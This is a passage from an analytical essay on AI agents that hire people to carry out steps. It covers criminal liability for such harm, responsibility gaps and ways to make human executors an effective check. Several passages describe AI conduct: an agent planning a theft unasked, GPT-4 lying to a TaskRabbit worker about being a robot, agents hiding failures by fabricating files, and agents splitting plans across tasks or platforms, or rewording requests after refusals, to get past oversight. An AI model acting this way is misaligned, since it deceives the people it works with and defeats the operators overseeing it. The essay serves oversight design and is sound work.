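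To catch a divided plan, the operator would have to compare tasks. It might find the same account asking about one address in several ways, or two workers heading for the same person on the same afternoon. An AI model could read every listing on a site of RentAHuman's size and look for such connections. No published test appears to have measured how many divided plans this would find, or how many innocent customers it would flag. It might flag someone organising a surprise party, for example, because they also send several people to one address and ask them to keep quiet about it.

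A director can also spread the steps over several platforms. If it randomly assigns 25 of 50 steps to each of two platforms, the chance that both revealing steps end up on the same one falls to just under half (24 in 49). RentAHuman's direct rivals were nearly empty in 2026, but a director can also use general platforms such as TaskRabbit, where GPT-4's worker came from. An AI's request there would be among thousands for ordinary household jobs.

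## Who is responsible when the executor did not understand

When a harmful plan succeeds because nobody who carried it out understood it, a court may have to decide who committed the crime. If a person directed the plan, criminal law normally treats that person as the offender under a long-standing rule. The rule applies when an *innocent agent* carries out the crime, meaning someone without the knowledge or intent that would make them guilty.

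### How innocent agency works

In an English case from 1840, a mother who wanted her baby to die gave the baby's nurse poison and said it was medicine. The nurse did not use it, but a five-year-old boy found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder because the law treated the boy's act as hers, according to *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide for legal practitioners from the Australian Attorney-General's Department.

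Under Australia's federal criminal code, the director commits an offence if they have the state of mind it requires, such as an intention to kill, and cause another person to do something that would have been an offence if the director had done it. A smuggler who sends drugs with an unwitting traveller therefore commits an offence when the traveller enters Australia.

English law disregards the innocent agent's part and treats the person who directed the agent as the *principal*, the one who commits the offence, according to *Secondary Parties Crime*, a summary by the barristers' chambers 6KBW. Under a rule like this, if the two women who attacked Kim Jong-nam really believed they were playing a prank, the men who recruited them were the murderers.

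### Why the rule needs a human director

Suppose an AI agent sends the bookkeeper to the bank to move a customer's money. If the agent's owner is a thief who told it to do this, the rule still works, because the owner intended and caused the theft. The AI agent makes no more difference than a forged letter would. Notes to the US criminal code (GPO, 2011) cover crimes committed through an "innocent agent or instrumentality".

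Now suppose the owner only asked the agent to improve the firm's cash flow, and the agent came up with the theft by itself. The bookkeeper thinks the payment is ordinary, and the owner knows nothing about it. The agent planned the theft, but it is not a legal person and the law does not recognise it as having a guilty mind. It therefore meets neither part of the Australian rule, since moving the money would not have been an offence if the agent had done it directly.

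The Crown Prosecution Service's *Secondary Liability*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, says that every offence has at least one principal, who performs or causes the criminal act with the required state of mind. The second version of the bank errand may have no principal, so perhaps nobody has committed theft even though the customer's money is gone. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) describes a potential "liability gap" of this kind, in which it is hard to trace blame for an AI agent's act back to a user, owner or programmer.

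### Krook's three scenarios

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, examines what happens under UK law when an AI agent commits a crime by hiring people online.

In his first scenario, an owner tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to establish a company and organise meetings. The owner returns weeks later and is shocked.

In the second, the owner is anonymous. They may have hidden behind a shell company or used an open model that requires no account. Investigators then can't tell whether the agent followed its instructions or departed from them.

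In the third case, agents instruct other agents, perhaps built by different companies, and those agents hire people. Each person may know only about their own branch of the plan.

| Scenario | Is the owner liable? | Is the developer liable? | Is the executor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds a lawful request | No, they intended no crime | No, they intended no crime | Only if they knew |
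| The owner is anonymous | No, nobody can identify them | Unlikely | Only if they knew |
| Several agents hire several people | Only if they intended a crime | Very unlikely | Only if they knew |

The executor's legal position is the same in all three scenarios, but their practical position is worst in the second. As Krook points out, they may be the only human the police can identify, which gives the police a strong incentive to find a way to hold them responsible. They may also hold the best evidence against the agent's owner, because the agent's messages could reveal what the owner asked for.

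Krook adds two more scenarios, one with a criminal owner and one with a group of owners, and counts the outcomes for four parties in each of the five. The party is clearly liable in only one of the 20 outcomes. In ten, liability depends on things like knowledge or negligence, and in nine the party is not liable. This count makes the gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine are for the AI agent itself, and one person can be guilty of a crime even when the other parties are not liable.

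In another respect the gap is wider than Krook describes. He writes that if an owner orders one crime and the agent commits a bigger one of the same kind, the owner's liability depends on whether they foresaw the bigger crime as possible. He relies on a 1985 ruling that, according to the Crown Prosecution Service, the UK's highest courts rejected in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence that someone intended to help with the second crime, and it may not be enough to prove that intent.

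### What Krook would change

Krook relies mainly on *strict liability*, which makes someone responsible for a harm even if they neither intended it nor were careless. He would apply it to owners for risks that are common knowledge, and would also create an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI's safeguards. He compares the owner to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who is liable if it escapes. He concedes that strict liability would probably not cover an agent that had never misbehaved before, and that the new offence could burden people doing legitimate research.

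Krook would infer an AI developer's state of mind from its systems and policies, an approach he takes from Australian corporate law. A company that did no safety testing could then be reckless even if no individual employee meant any harm. Developers would also face strict liability for risks to society as a whole, as chemical manufacturers do for some kinds of pollution. He rejects punishing the AI itself, partly because a user could open a new chat and commit the same crime again.

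His proposals for executors contain two standards. In one passage, he expects courts to develop a duty of reasonable care, so that someone who accepted a huge transfer of money from an AI agent without looking into it would be negligent. In his conclusion, he proposes strict liability for executors, as for owners, when the risk is common knowledge. A court would need to ask what the executor did to check under the first standard but not under the second.

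How far strict liability extends then depends on what counts as a common-knowledge risk. Almost everyone knows that AI agents sometimes give bad instructions. If that general knowledge were enough, executors would be liable for nearly every harm they helped to cause, including harms they could not have detected. If the executor had to know about the particular kind of danger, such as laundering money through a personal account, strict liability would add much less to a duty of care.

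### The gap and the crumple zone

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias introduced that term and argued that nobody can justly be blamed for some of the things that learning machines do. He holds that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. Someone who operates an ordinary machine by its manual meets these conditions, but a machine that keeps learning after its sale may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

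Matthias objects to the proposal that a human expert verify a machine's decisions and take responsibility for them. His example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, he argues, nobody would need the software. Many executors likewise rely on an AI's directions because no expert is there.

People may fill such a gap by blaming the wrong person, who becomes a *moral crumple zone*, a term Passi and Singh also use. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they had only limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

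One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also put off repairing a part that had been causing problems for weeks.

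Another example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the automatic braking that would probably have stopped the car in time. The safety driver had been looking down. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and charged the driver, according to *Operational Agency* (2026). The driver was partly at fault because she failed at a job she had accepted, but she had no part in designing the software.

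Elish writes about public blame more than legal liability, and she doesn't think operators are always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose. The operators had no way to see the fault. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months on them and traced them to the manufacturer's software.

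### A novice who harms someone in good faith

Suppose the tenant who is replacing a ceiling lamp leaves the earth wire unconnected because an AI agent told her to. Two years after she moves out, the lamp's metal body becomes live and kills the next tenant.

By Matthias's test, she is not responsible for the missing connection. She was free to refuse the step but didn't know what the wire was for. She might still bear some responsibility for attempting electrical work she knew she didn't understand.

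The developer has a weaker excuse than the makers of the machines Matthias describes. Bad advice about earth wires is a predictable mistake, and a developer can test for it before releasing the agent. Even Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling an unpredictable machine without proper warnings. So the gap in responsibility for this death is smaller than it first seems. It might be more accurate to say that the person easiest to blame is not the one who could most easily have prevented it.

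The tenant could easily become a moral crumple zone. An electrician who inspects the lamp will see bad wiring, and the landlord will remember who did it. Elish's operators had limited control over a machine, but the tenant had full control of the screwdriver and lacked only knowledge, so others can more easily say that she should have stopped. The Therac-25 operators escaped blame because investigators could examine the software. To escape it the same way, the tenant would need to have kept her conversation with the agent.

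### Two fatal injections

Courts have dealt with similar cases in which a human gave the instructions. Vincristine is a cancer drug that doctors inject into a vein, and it is usually fatal if injected into the spine. In 1997, a 12-year-old boy at a London hospital was due to have vincristine injected into a vein and another drug into his spine at the same time. The anaesthetist had never injected such drugs into the spine, so he telephoned a blood specialist and asked whether he should just inject them. The specialist said "Yes". The anaesthetist injected the vincristine into the boy's spine, and the boy died.

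Prosecutors charged both doctors with manslaughter but dropped the case after deciding that the cause was a series of mishaps and failings in the hospital's system rather than gross negligence by either man (Dyer, 1999, *Doctors cleared of manslaughter*).

In early 2001, a junior doctor in Nottingham gave an 18-year-old the same fatal spinal injection, under the direction of a registrar who had just started at the hospital. The registrar later told police that he had thought it was a different drug (The Independent, *Doctor admits manslaughter after error with injection killed teenager*). He pleaded guilty to manslaughter and was sentenced to eight months in prison (Irish Examiner, *Doctor jailed for killing cancer patient*). The medical regulator reprimanded the junior doctor. The hospital admitted liability and compensated the patient's parents (Gray, 2002, *Doctor on killing charge over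 cancer drug blunder*).

In the Nottingham case, the heaviest blame fell on the registrar who ordered the injection, even though someone else carried it out. If an AI had given the same order, prosecutors could not have charged it. They would have had to decide whether to charge the junior doctor, the hospital, the developer, or nobody. The parents could still have received compensation, because a hospital can pay for a death without proof that a particular person had a guilty mind.

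### What each rule rewards

Liability rules also affect what executors do before they carry out an instruction. Suppose an errand pays $25, one errand in 1,000 is part of a crime, and an executor found liable must pay $10,000.

If the law punishes only those who knew, an executor who asks no questions risks no punishment. Asking takes time and may cost them the $25. If the answer is alarming and they go ahead anyway, they become liable. An executor who cares only about money therefore does best by not asking.

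If ignorance is no defence, each errand costs the executor an average of $10. An executor who could catch half of the criminal errands by checking would save $5 per errand, which may be worth a few minutes of work. But if every step looks harmless, checking saves nothing. The executor can then only demand about $10 more per errand or stop taking errands, and the people who most need the money will keep taking them the longest.

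The best argument for punishing only those who knew is that it is unfair to punish someone for a harm they could not have recognised. This rule also makes witnesses more likely to come forward. An executor who realises afterwards what an errand was for can take the agent's messages to the police without confessing to a crime. Under strict liability they would be incriminating themselves, so they might stay silent, and the police might lose their only lead to an anonymous owner.

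The law can also reduce the incentive to avoid asking questions. Krook notes that a "don't ask questions" attitude may count as wilful ignorance, which courts can treat as knowledge. But in a 1990 US case about a landlord whose tenant ran illegal gambling in the house, the court required an active step to avoid learning the truth. It reasoned that without this requirement, people who had merely been careless would be guilty of knowing. An executor who simply isn't curious would therefore probably not count as wilfully ignorant.

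The best argument for rejecting ignorance as a defence is that anyone can claim it, and criminal owners would want to hire people who never ask questions. If executors faced real penalties, many would turn down unexplained tasks, and honest owners would have to explain the tasks to find workers. Victims could also seek compensation from the executors. This argument is strong when a quick check would reveal the harm, but it is weak if the executor could not have discovered the harm by checking.

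A duty of reasonable care avoids the worst results of both rules. It would hold liable someone who accepted a huge unexplained transfer, but not someone who closed the valve an apparently competent agent had described. But an executor can meet this duty and still do harm. The TaskRabbit worker who asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot was sensible to ask, but the answer was a lie. If the job had been part of a crime, asking might have protected the worker in court but still not prevented harm to the victim.

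### Why liability does not supply knowledge

Being *answerable* for a step means having to explain it or face a penalty for it afterwards, which is different from overseeing it. The prospect of a penalty can make people more careful, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to recognize which details matter.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, another of Elish's cases, shows that motivation may help little when people don't understand what is happening. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. They had a little over four minutes to correct this. Their own lives depended on it, so the threat of prosecution could hardly have made them try harder. They were trained pilots and the remedy was basic, but shortly before the plane hit the sea, one of them said "we don't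 understand anything".

Airbus already knew the sensors on this model could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Liability can do more good when it falls on someone with the knowledge and time to prevent the harm. A developer that expects to pay damages for bad electrical advice can test the advice on thousands of hypothetical lamps. The AI Act's oversight duties likewise fall on providers and deployers, not on whoever carries out a step.

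The vincristine deaths also suggest that prosecuting the people nearest to an error may not stop it from happening again. In 1991, a court convicted two junior doctors of manslaughter over a similar injection, though they won their appeal. By early 1999 the mistake had happened at least ten times in British hospitals, according to Dyer, and it happened again in Nottingham two years later. Nobody knows how many more cases there would have been without the prosecutions. But in the London case, a nurse had taken the vincristine into the operating theatre because she did not know the hospital had a rule against it.

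## What would make the executor a real check

An executor stops a bad instruction only if they notice it, refuse it and the refusal takes effect. The share of bad instructions they stop is therefore the product of three chances:

share stopped = chance of noticing × chance of refusing once they have noticed × chance that the refusal takes effect

The chances multiply, so a low chance at any one step keeps the total low, even if the other two are high. An executor who notices 90% of bad instructions and refuses 90% of those will stop only about 8% of all bad instructions if just one refusal in ten has any effect.

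### More stops or better stops

Suppose an AI agent gives an executor 1,000 steps, 20 of them bad. The executor notices 40% of the bad steps and wrongly doubts 5% of the good ones, and every refusal takes effect. These figures are assumptions, since nobody seems to have measured them for people who work for AI agents. With them, the executor would correctly doubt eight bad steps and mistakenly doubt 49 good ones.

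Whether an executor with doubts refuses depends partly on how the director behaves. When a surgeon gave medical students a wrong order in a simulated operation, 30% refused if the surgeon had made discouraging remarks and 82% if the remarks had been encouraging. Suppose the executor acts on doubts at these rates, whether or not the doubts are right.

| | Discouraged (30% of doubts become refusals) | Encouraged (82%) |
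|---|---|---|
| Bad steps stopped, out of 20 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Good steps stopped, out of 980 | 14.7 | 40.2 |
| Share of stops that are justified | 14% | 14% |

Encouragement prevents almost three times as much harm, but it adds about six false stops for each extra bad step stopped. It doesn't make the stops more accurate, because it only changes whether people act on the doubts they already have. In practice it might make them less accurate, because discouraged people may still speak up about the doubts they are surest of, and encouragement would then bring out the weaker ones.

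Better knowledge makes stops more accurate. If the encouraged executor learned enough to notice 80% of the bad steps and wrongly doubt only 2% of the good ones, they would stop about 13 bad steps and 16 good ones, and 45% of their stops would be justified.

*Signal detection theory* is the standard way to separate knowledge from caution. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for errors in an AI's output. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, and *response bias* is how readily they report an error when they see some sign of one. The usual measure of sensitivity, called d′, compares how often someone doubts bad steps with how often they doubt good ones:

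d′ = z(share of bad steps doubted) − z(share of good steps doubted)

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The executor who doubts 40% of bad steps and 5% of good ones has a d′ of −0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.4.

That executor could doubt 80% of the bad steps just by becoming more suspicious. But with d′ unchanged, they would also doubt about 29% of the good steps. They would have 16 justified doubts and 285 mistaken ones, so only about 5% of their doubts would be justified. An owner who tells executors to "be careful" may do little more than make them more suspicious.

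A test that counts only the errors caught can make a checker look excellent even when it also rejects nearly all correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models decide whether to accept restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The researchers varied how detailed an account of the checking came with each recommendation, and always showed the models the review that exposed the error. The models rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%.

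### When the AI agent can ask somebody else

The example with 1,000 steps assumed that every refusal works, which is often false because the AI agent can hire a replacement. Suppose each person it asks refuses with probability 0.9, independently of the others, which is a higher refusal rate than that of the encouraged medical students. The chance that the first ten people all refuse is 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35. The agent therefore has a 65% chance of finding someone willing among the first ten people, and an 88% chance among the first 20.

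In practice, refusals aren't independent. If an instruction is openly monstrous, nearly everyone may refuse it. But the agent can change its message after each refusal, so the tenth person may hear a much more convincing story than the first. One advantage of replacing people who refuse is that it corrects mistaken refusals. If one courier needlessly refuses to deliver a birthday cake, the next can take it.

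A refusal does more when the person also reports it to someone who can halt the whole project. Suppose one in five of the people who refuse does this. Each person then has a 10% chance of accepting, an 18% chance of refusing and reporting, and a 72% chance of refusing without reporting. The project goes ahead only if someone accepts before anyone reports. The chance of that among the first ten people is 34%, compared with 65% if nobody reported.

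*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of report in its framework for human oversight. The framework has separate layers of overseers. Some watch individual outputs as they appear, others look for patterns and can redesign the system, and others enforce rules and contracts. Someone who finds a risk they can't deal with passes it to a layer that can. The paper also holds that oversight doesn't happen unless somebody assigns it. An executor would at least need to know that reporting is part of the job and whom to tell.

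The AI agent's owner is the natural person for an executor to tell about a problem, and the executor needs a way to reach the owner without going through the agent. An agent that has misjudged a situation may also misjudge whether a complaint about it is worth passing on, or may even hide the complaint. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed their failures from the people they worked for, for example by fabricating files. The marketplace that lists the jobs could avoid this problem by printing the owner's telephone number on each one.

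If the owner is a thief, the executor needs to report to the marketplace or the police instead. The marketplace could then refuse to list the same step again until someone has investigated the report. Without a report, it might miss the step, because automated screening can pass a task that looks harmless on its own.

Reports take time to read. If the executor in the example reported every doubt, the owner would receive 57 reports per 1,000 steps, 49 of them mistaken. An owner who has read 20 mistaken reports in a row may not read the next one carefully.

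### Getting people to act on their doubts

Training people to speak up, the obvious way to get more of them to refuse, did not significantly help in a randomised trial of 71 practising anaesthesiologists in Boston. *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016) reports that 35 of them attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated case and 36 attended it afterwards. The simulation gave each of them three occasions to speak up, one each to a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist, and the workshop made no significant difference on any of the three.

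A trial of this size could have missed a modest benefit, and other results are more encouraging. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, report that a similar workshop did improve how anaesthesiologists spoke up, though the participants knew they would have chances to practise. An older review, *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, found two studies in which junior doctors spoke up more after training. But the 14 programmes that O'Donovan and McAuliffe examined had mixed results, and few used objective measures. AHRQ PSNet's *Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces*, which summarises a review of 34 studies, concludes that no single approach suits every setting.

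The Boston anaesthesiologists' own explanations suggest why training might fail. The obstacle they mentioned most often was uncertainty about whether there was a problem. They also mentioned respect for the colleague's experience and fear of the consequences. A workshop can teach people how to word a concern, but it can't tell them whether a particular concern is right. The anaesthesiologists said it helped to be certain about the consequences of speaking up and to have a second opinion.

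In the experiment with medical students, a few sentences from the surgeon changed behaviour far more than 50 minutes of teaching did in Boston. The comparison is loose, because the students were much less experienced, but it suggests that changing how the director behaves works better than training the executor. Training is also impractical for somebody hired for a single errand. One of the programmes that O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed took an approach similar to the surgeon's, showing nurses videos in which senior staff said they expected and supported speaking up. The nurses' scores on a speaking-up survey improved, while those of a comparison group did not.

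An AI agent can invite objections with almost no effort. Before the bookkeeper leaves for the bank, the agent can write, "If anything about this payment looks odd to you, stop and tell me." The agent's developer or the marketplace should add this line automatically, because an agent serving a thief would leave it out.

An invitation to stop is less convincing if the executor loses their fee by stopping. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody oversee an output if they benefit from its approval. That would rule out an executor who earns $25 only by finishing a step. On RentAHuman, a worker who stops has to hope the poster will accept their reasons and still approve the payment.

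A marketplace could instead pay the full fee to anyone who stops and gives a reason. In the example with 1,000 steps, at $25 each, the encouraged executor's 47 stops would cost about $1,170 in fees for unfinished work. That is less than 5% of total wages, or about $178 for each bad step prevented, plus the cost of the delays. Some people would surely take jobs, invent a doubt and collect the money. Paying half the fee or limiting the number of paid stops would discourage this, but would also discourage some honest stops. No experiment seems to have tested whether guaranteed pay makes people hired by AI agents refuse more often.

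### What to tell the executor before a step

Executors would notice more errors if they knew what a step was for and what should happen afterwards. Suppose the agent managing the flats writes, "Close the red valve by the tank to cut off the water to the top floor. The pipe above it should go quiet within a minute." An executor who closed the wrong valve would hear the water still running and could stop before the next step. They could also compare the stated purpose with what they already know, for example if a tenant has told them that the leak is in the basement.

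The order of the conversation matters too. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, so that it doesn't sway them. A novice may have no view on which valve to close, but can still describe the room first. If the agent asked how many red valves were near the tank before it mentioned closing one, it would learn that its plan of the building was wrong, which it would not learn from hearing the novice read back the instruction.

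A pause before each irreversible step gives the executor time to look again or call someone. If 50 of the 1,000 steps are irreversible and each pause lasts five minutes, the pauses add about four hours. Pausing before every step would add 83 hours, and people would probably let the pauses pass without doing anything. The executor also needs a specific task during each pause, such as checking the name on the account, because they learn nothing by just waiting.

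Pausing and inviting objections can do harm, as when an emergency dispatcher needs a caller to start chest compressions at once. These measures suit jobs in which leaving a step undone is safe, at least for a while.

### Why the director's explanation is weak evidence

An executor with doubts may ask the AI agent to justify the step. The answer can expose a slip, but a plausible answer is weak evidence that the agent is right or honest. An agent that had sincerely misread an invoice, or one working for a thief, would give a plausible reason for the payment, just as a sound agent would.

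Suppose 2% of payments are bad, and the agent can give a plausible reason for 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. Hearing a plausible reason should lower the bookkeeper's estimate of the chance that a payment is bad only from 2% to 1.9%. Now suppose the bookkeeper instead calls the supplier, using the number on an old contract. If the supplier would confirm 95% of good payments and only 5% of bad ones, a confirmation lowers the chance to about 0.1%. These percentages are invented, but a more eloquent explanation from the agent could not replace the call.

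Explanations may also reassure people more than they should. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge whether an AI agent's answers were correct. Each employee used both an ordinary record of the agent's steps and a version that added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

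Participants who found an error took about 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 without it. Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with the checklist and 73% without it, a difference too small to mean much in a study of 12 people. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it. The ticks on the checklist followed the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement the agent wrongly thought was met still got a green tick. Some participants defended wrong answers by saying that the agent's plan was reasonable.

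So telling executors the purpose of each step may not be enough. A purpose helps if the executor can check it against something the director doesn't control, such as the sound of a pipe. Otherwise it may only make them more comfortable, as the story about a video show may have done for the women who attacked Kim Jong-nam. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, some of the accounts included a false claim to have verified the requirement that the restaurant failed. The models still rejected those restaurants because they could read the customer review that contradicted the claim. Evidence like that would probably help an executor more than a better explanation would.

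### A second checker with separate information

Few executors can gather all the evidence themselves, so a second person could check their doubts. Many hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines. But *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence that two checkers were better than one. Of the three good-quality studies, only one linked double-checking to fewer errors.

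One likely reason is that the second nurse rarely starts from scratch. In a *primed* check, the second nurse already knows the first nurse's answer and only confirms it. In an *independent* check, the second nurse works out the answer alone and then compares it with the first. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how nurses can comply with the rule more than 90% of the time while only about 1% of their checks are fully independent. Junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work, and each nurse may rely on the other to be careful.

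*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), a study that observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children, found no benefit from primed double-checks over single checks. But when nurses double-checked a medicine without being required to, errors were less common and less serious, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study. Nurses who choose to double-check may do it more attentively, but they may also be more careful in general.

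Checkers can also look at an error without recognising it. In the simulated emergencies described in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could have caught 29 errors when they double-checked the medicine, but all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error.

An executor's second checker should know the field and have information that didn't come from the director. If two people each notice 40% of bad payments and their mistakes are unrelated, together they notice 64%. But if both read the same forged invoice, the second may add almost nothing. The bookkeeper's colleague should start from the order and the delivery note, and decide what the firm owes before seeing the AI agent's payment instruction.

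A competent checker can also filter out false stops. Suppose the executor in the example sends all 57 doubts to an expert who judges 90% of good and bad steps correctly. The expert would stop about seven of the eight bad steps and five of the 49 good ones, raising the share of justified stops from 14% to 60%. Asking the expert is also easier for the executor than refusing. The 12 bad steps that the executor never doubted would still go through, unless the expert also looked at every irreversible step.

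Checking selectively saves time. In the study of children's medicines, a double-check took 6.4 minutes on average. At that rate, a second person would need 107 hours to check all 1,000 steps but about six hours to check the 57 doubtful ones. Zhao and colleagues advise hospitals to reserve double-checking for higher-risk situations.

The second checker could be another AI, which would be faster and cheaper than an expert. It would need its own access to the evidence, and a model of the same kind as the director might miss the same errors. There is also reason to measure how many good steps it rejects, because three of the five models in Chen and colleagues' experiment became more suspicious when the accounts became longer. The two most advanced models hardly changed their behaviour.

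### Whether long use of AI wears the check away

Even a well-designed check may weaken with time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the irony of automation, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are less prepared to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think that people who supervise AI agents likewise lose skill and attention, and tire of approving one request after another.

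They also describe a feedback loop that could make the problem worse. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write smooth, confident summaries, which are harder to question.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper without new experiments, and their evidence is uneven. Some of it concerns people who used AI for tasks such as writing an essay, which is different from supervising an agent. Some comes from programmers who report that they struggle to keep paying attention. Critics could reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people judge the results of a search engine but authorise the actions of an agent, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. That difference is real, but it doesn't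 show how large or lasting the loss of skill will be.

The argument matters least for a stranger who does one errand, since they have no relevant skill to lose and don't work with the agent for long. It matters more for people who work with an AI agent every day, who are otherwise the best placed to check its instructions. A bookkeeper who once matched every invoice to an order may forget what a suspicious invoice looks like after two years of carrying out an agent's payments. A newcomer who has only followed the agent may never learn to recognize one.

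Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include regular practice without AI, breaks, and moving people between tasks. The bookkeeper could process every tenth invoice by hand, which would give up about a tenth of the time the agent saves. Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may dislike systems designed to stop them from relying on AI too much, and an owner who bought an agent to save time may also dislike such systems.

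They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Doing this with executors would replace the calculation's assumed 40% with a measured rate. If an executor caught 20 of 50 planted errors, their true rate would probably lie between 28% and 54%. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, because otherwise the executor would only learn to spot the planted ones.

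Such tests have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. A planted error must also be harmless if nobody catches it. For instance, the agent could give the bookkeeper the number of another account the firm owns, so that a missed error would only move money between the firm's accounts.
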